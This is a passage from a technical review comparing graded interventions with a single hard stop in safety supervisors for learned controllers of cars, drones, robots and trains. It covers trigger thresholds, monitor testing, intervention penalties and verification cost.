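The limits made no clear difference with ordinary instructions, but with detailed instructions the score fell by 4.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model using the extra information to avoid hazards with sharper steering, which the 80% limit then cut short. An incomplete swerve can be more harmful than not swerving at all. The explanation is plausible because the limits were the only active part of the supervisor, but the researchers did not repeat the test without the limits. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores also overlap slightly, so chance may account for some of the drop.

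If the explanation is right, *r* in the cost comparison can be greater than 1. A limit that blocks the controller's escape increases the risk and can never be the best response, however small its other drawbacks. A permanent limit also restricts every journey, including those where nothing goes wrong.

The switch never activated in the 96 runs, so it caused no nuisance interventions. But this doesn't show whether the switch would catch a wrong turn, whether the planner could take over in time, or whether switching works better than limiting. The runs covered only 16 different routes, and even if they had been independent, zero activations would be consistent with a true activation rate of up to about 3% per run.

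An inactive monitor does not show that the controller is safe. The supervised cars completed less than half of the average route, so the model was failing regularly in ways the two rules did not detect. To test the switch, the researchers would have had to cause the errors it was designed to handle, for example by deliberately making the model turn the wrong way. Heydari Shahna and colleagues took this approach when they injected position faults into their robot.

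Haroon and colleagues had the same problem with their three-dimensional drone. The override never activated in the final tests, but their calculations show that the backup might not have recovered the drone if it had. In the simplified model, errors under the backup eventually grow by about 19% per update at the chosen update interval. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the lack of overrides reflects how the trained agent behaved under the tested conditions and is not guaranteed.

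The emergency brake in the table shows how a hard response can fail because of its trigger threshold. A car approaching a stationary object at 10 m/s is two seconds away at 20 m, but braking at 6 m/s² would take only 8.3 m, so the supervisor brakes hard long before it needs to. Li and colleagues report that false alarms repeatedly halted the car until it ran out of time, and that the penalties for violations also got worse. A trigger based on braking distance might have made the same hard stop useful.

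### The case for a single hard stop

In *RESCUE*, the robot-alarm study discussed in the first section, a scripted recovery outperformed an immediate stop. Few studies compare the two directly, and the case for a hard stop rests mostly on arguments about situations those studies don't cover.

Some dangers grow too fast for a mild step to work. Haroon and colleagues' pendulum has a time constant of about 0.26 s, so near upright an uncorrected tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time. If the supervisor must act by 10° and a mild step takes 0.52 s to stop the growth, that step has to begin at about 1.4°, where ordinary balancing might trigger it constantly. The rule for spacing steps still applies, but the fastest worsening rate now increases with the tilt. A conventional controller crashed the three-dimensional drone after about 0.39 s when it sent commands only every 0.302 s, the trained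 agent's average interval.

A graded supervisor can handle fast dangers if it can skip steps, as ETCS does when the speed reading jumps. Its milder steps can still deal with slower problems.

When the cause is unknown, engineers cannot estimate how much of the risk a partial limit removes. At *p* = 0.03 in the earlier illustration, the expected loss under the limit is 7 if *r* is 0.2 and 29.5 if *r* is 0.95. If both values are equally likely, the average is about 18, so the supervisor should stop the system, for a loss of 10. This may be the case when a monitor detects only that the camera images look unfamiliar, because it does not identify which of the network's commands are still safe.

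Some limits help against many causes of failure. Halving a robot's speed cuts both its kinetic energy and its braking distance to a quarter, whether the network has misjudged a distance or failed to recognise a person. A stop also depends on an assumption about the cause. Cruise's robotaxi, for example, misread a collision and moved off again after stopping. Where standing still is known to be safe, an unexplained alarm is a good reason to stop. Elsewhere, a short period at low speed may give the monitor time to identify the problem.

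Several steps also give less protection than they seem to if they share a sensor. Suppose a train's speedometer reads 20% too low where the limit is 100 km/h. The ETCS thresholds of 104, 105.5 and 107.5 km/h then correspond to true speeds of about 130, 132 and 134 km/h, so all three steps come far too late.

A hard stop that used the same speedometer as the graded response would be just as late. A separate sensor for the last step fixes this in either design. The hard stop has an advantage only once the supervisor has detected the fault, because holding the brakes on requires no measurement. A speed limit needs a speed reading, and a backup controller that steers needs a position estimate. A supervisor can therefore use graded responses for most alarms and reserve the hard stop for when sensors disagree or fail.

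A controller that is still learning can come to rely on mild interventions. If a limiter slows a robot before every corner and the network isn't penalised for it, training gives the network no incentive to brake on its own. Hamilton and colleagues' agents, which weren't penalised for interventions, relied on 242 of them per run, and Zhao raised the same concern about shielded train controllers. A hard stop removes the incentive to rely on the monitor because it ends the task, so the controller gets no reward for completing it.

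Penalising each intervention can have the same effect without stopping, as the drop from 242 interventions to about one suggests, but it does not always work. Haroon and colleagues deducted 100 points for each override, yet the PPO agents on the pendulum either gave up long holds or kept running into the override. Some other agents did the same when the reward for long holds was high. Freezing the network before it goes into service stops it from adapting, but engineers still have to track how often the supervisor acts, because the next version may use up the margin again.

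Finally, designers have to verify every additional mode. A supervisor that can only run or stop has two modes and two transitions. Five modes with no restrictions have 20 transitions. The ETCS ceiling speed monitor has 14, because its five states can escalate to any higher state but can only return to normal. Separate limits add modes faster, since five limits that can each be on or off produce 32 combinations. Li and colleagues' steering limit shows how a limit can interfere with a manoeuvre that nobody had considered. In the cost illustration, the limit saves at most 7 units per alarm, so at least 10,000 alarms would be needed to recover 70,000 units of extra verification.

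Engineers can avoid most of that work if the last step protects the system whatever the earlier steps have done. They then need a full safety proof only for the last step, and mistakes in the earlier steps reduce performance but not safety. ETCS is built this way, but Heydari Shahna and colleagues' robot, whose braking relies on warning mode, is not. The earlier steps must also never block the last one or put the system in a state from which the last step cannot rescue it. If engineers cannot show this, a single hard stop is the better choice wherever the system can safely stand still.
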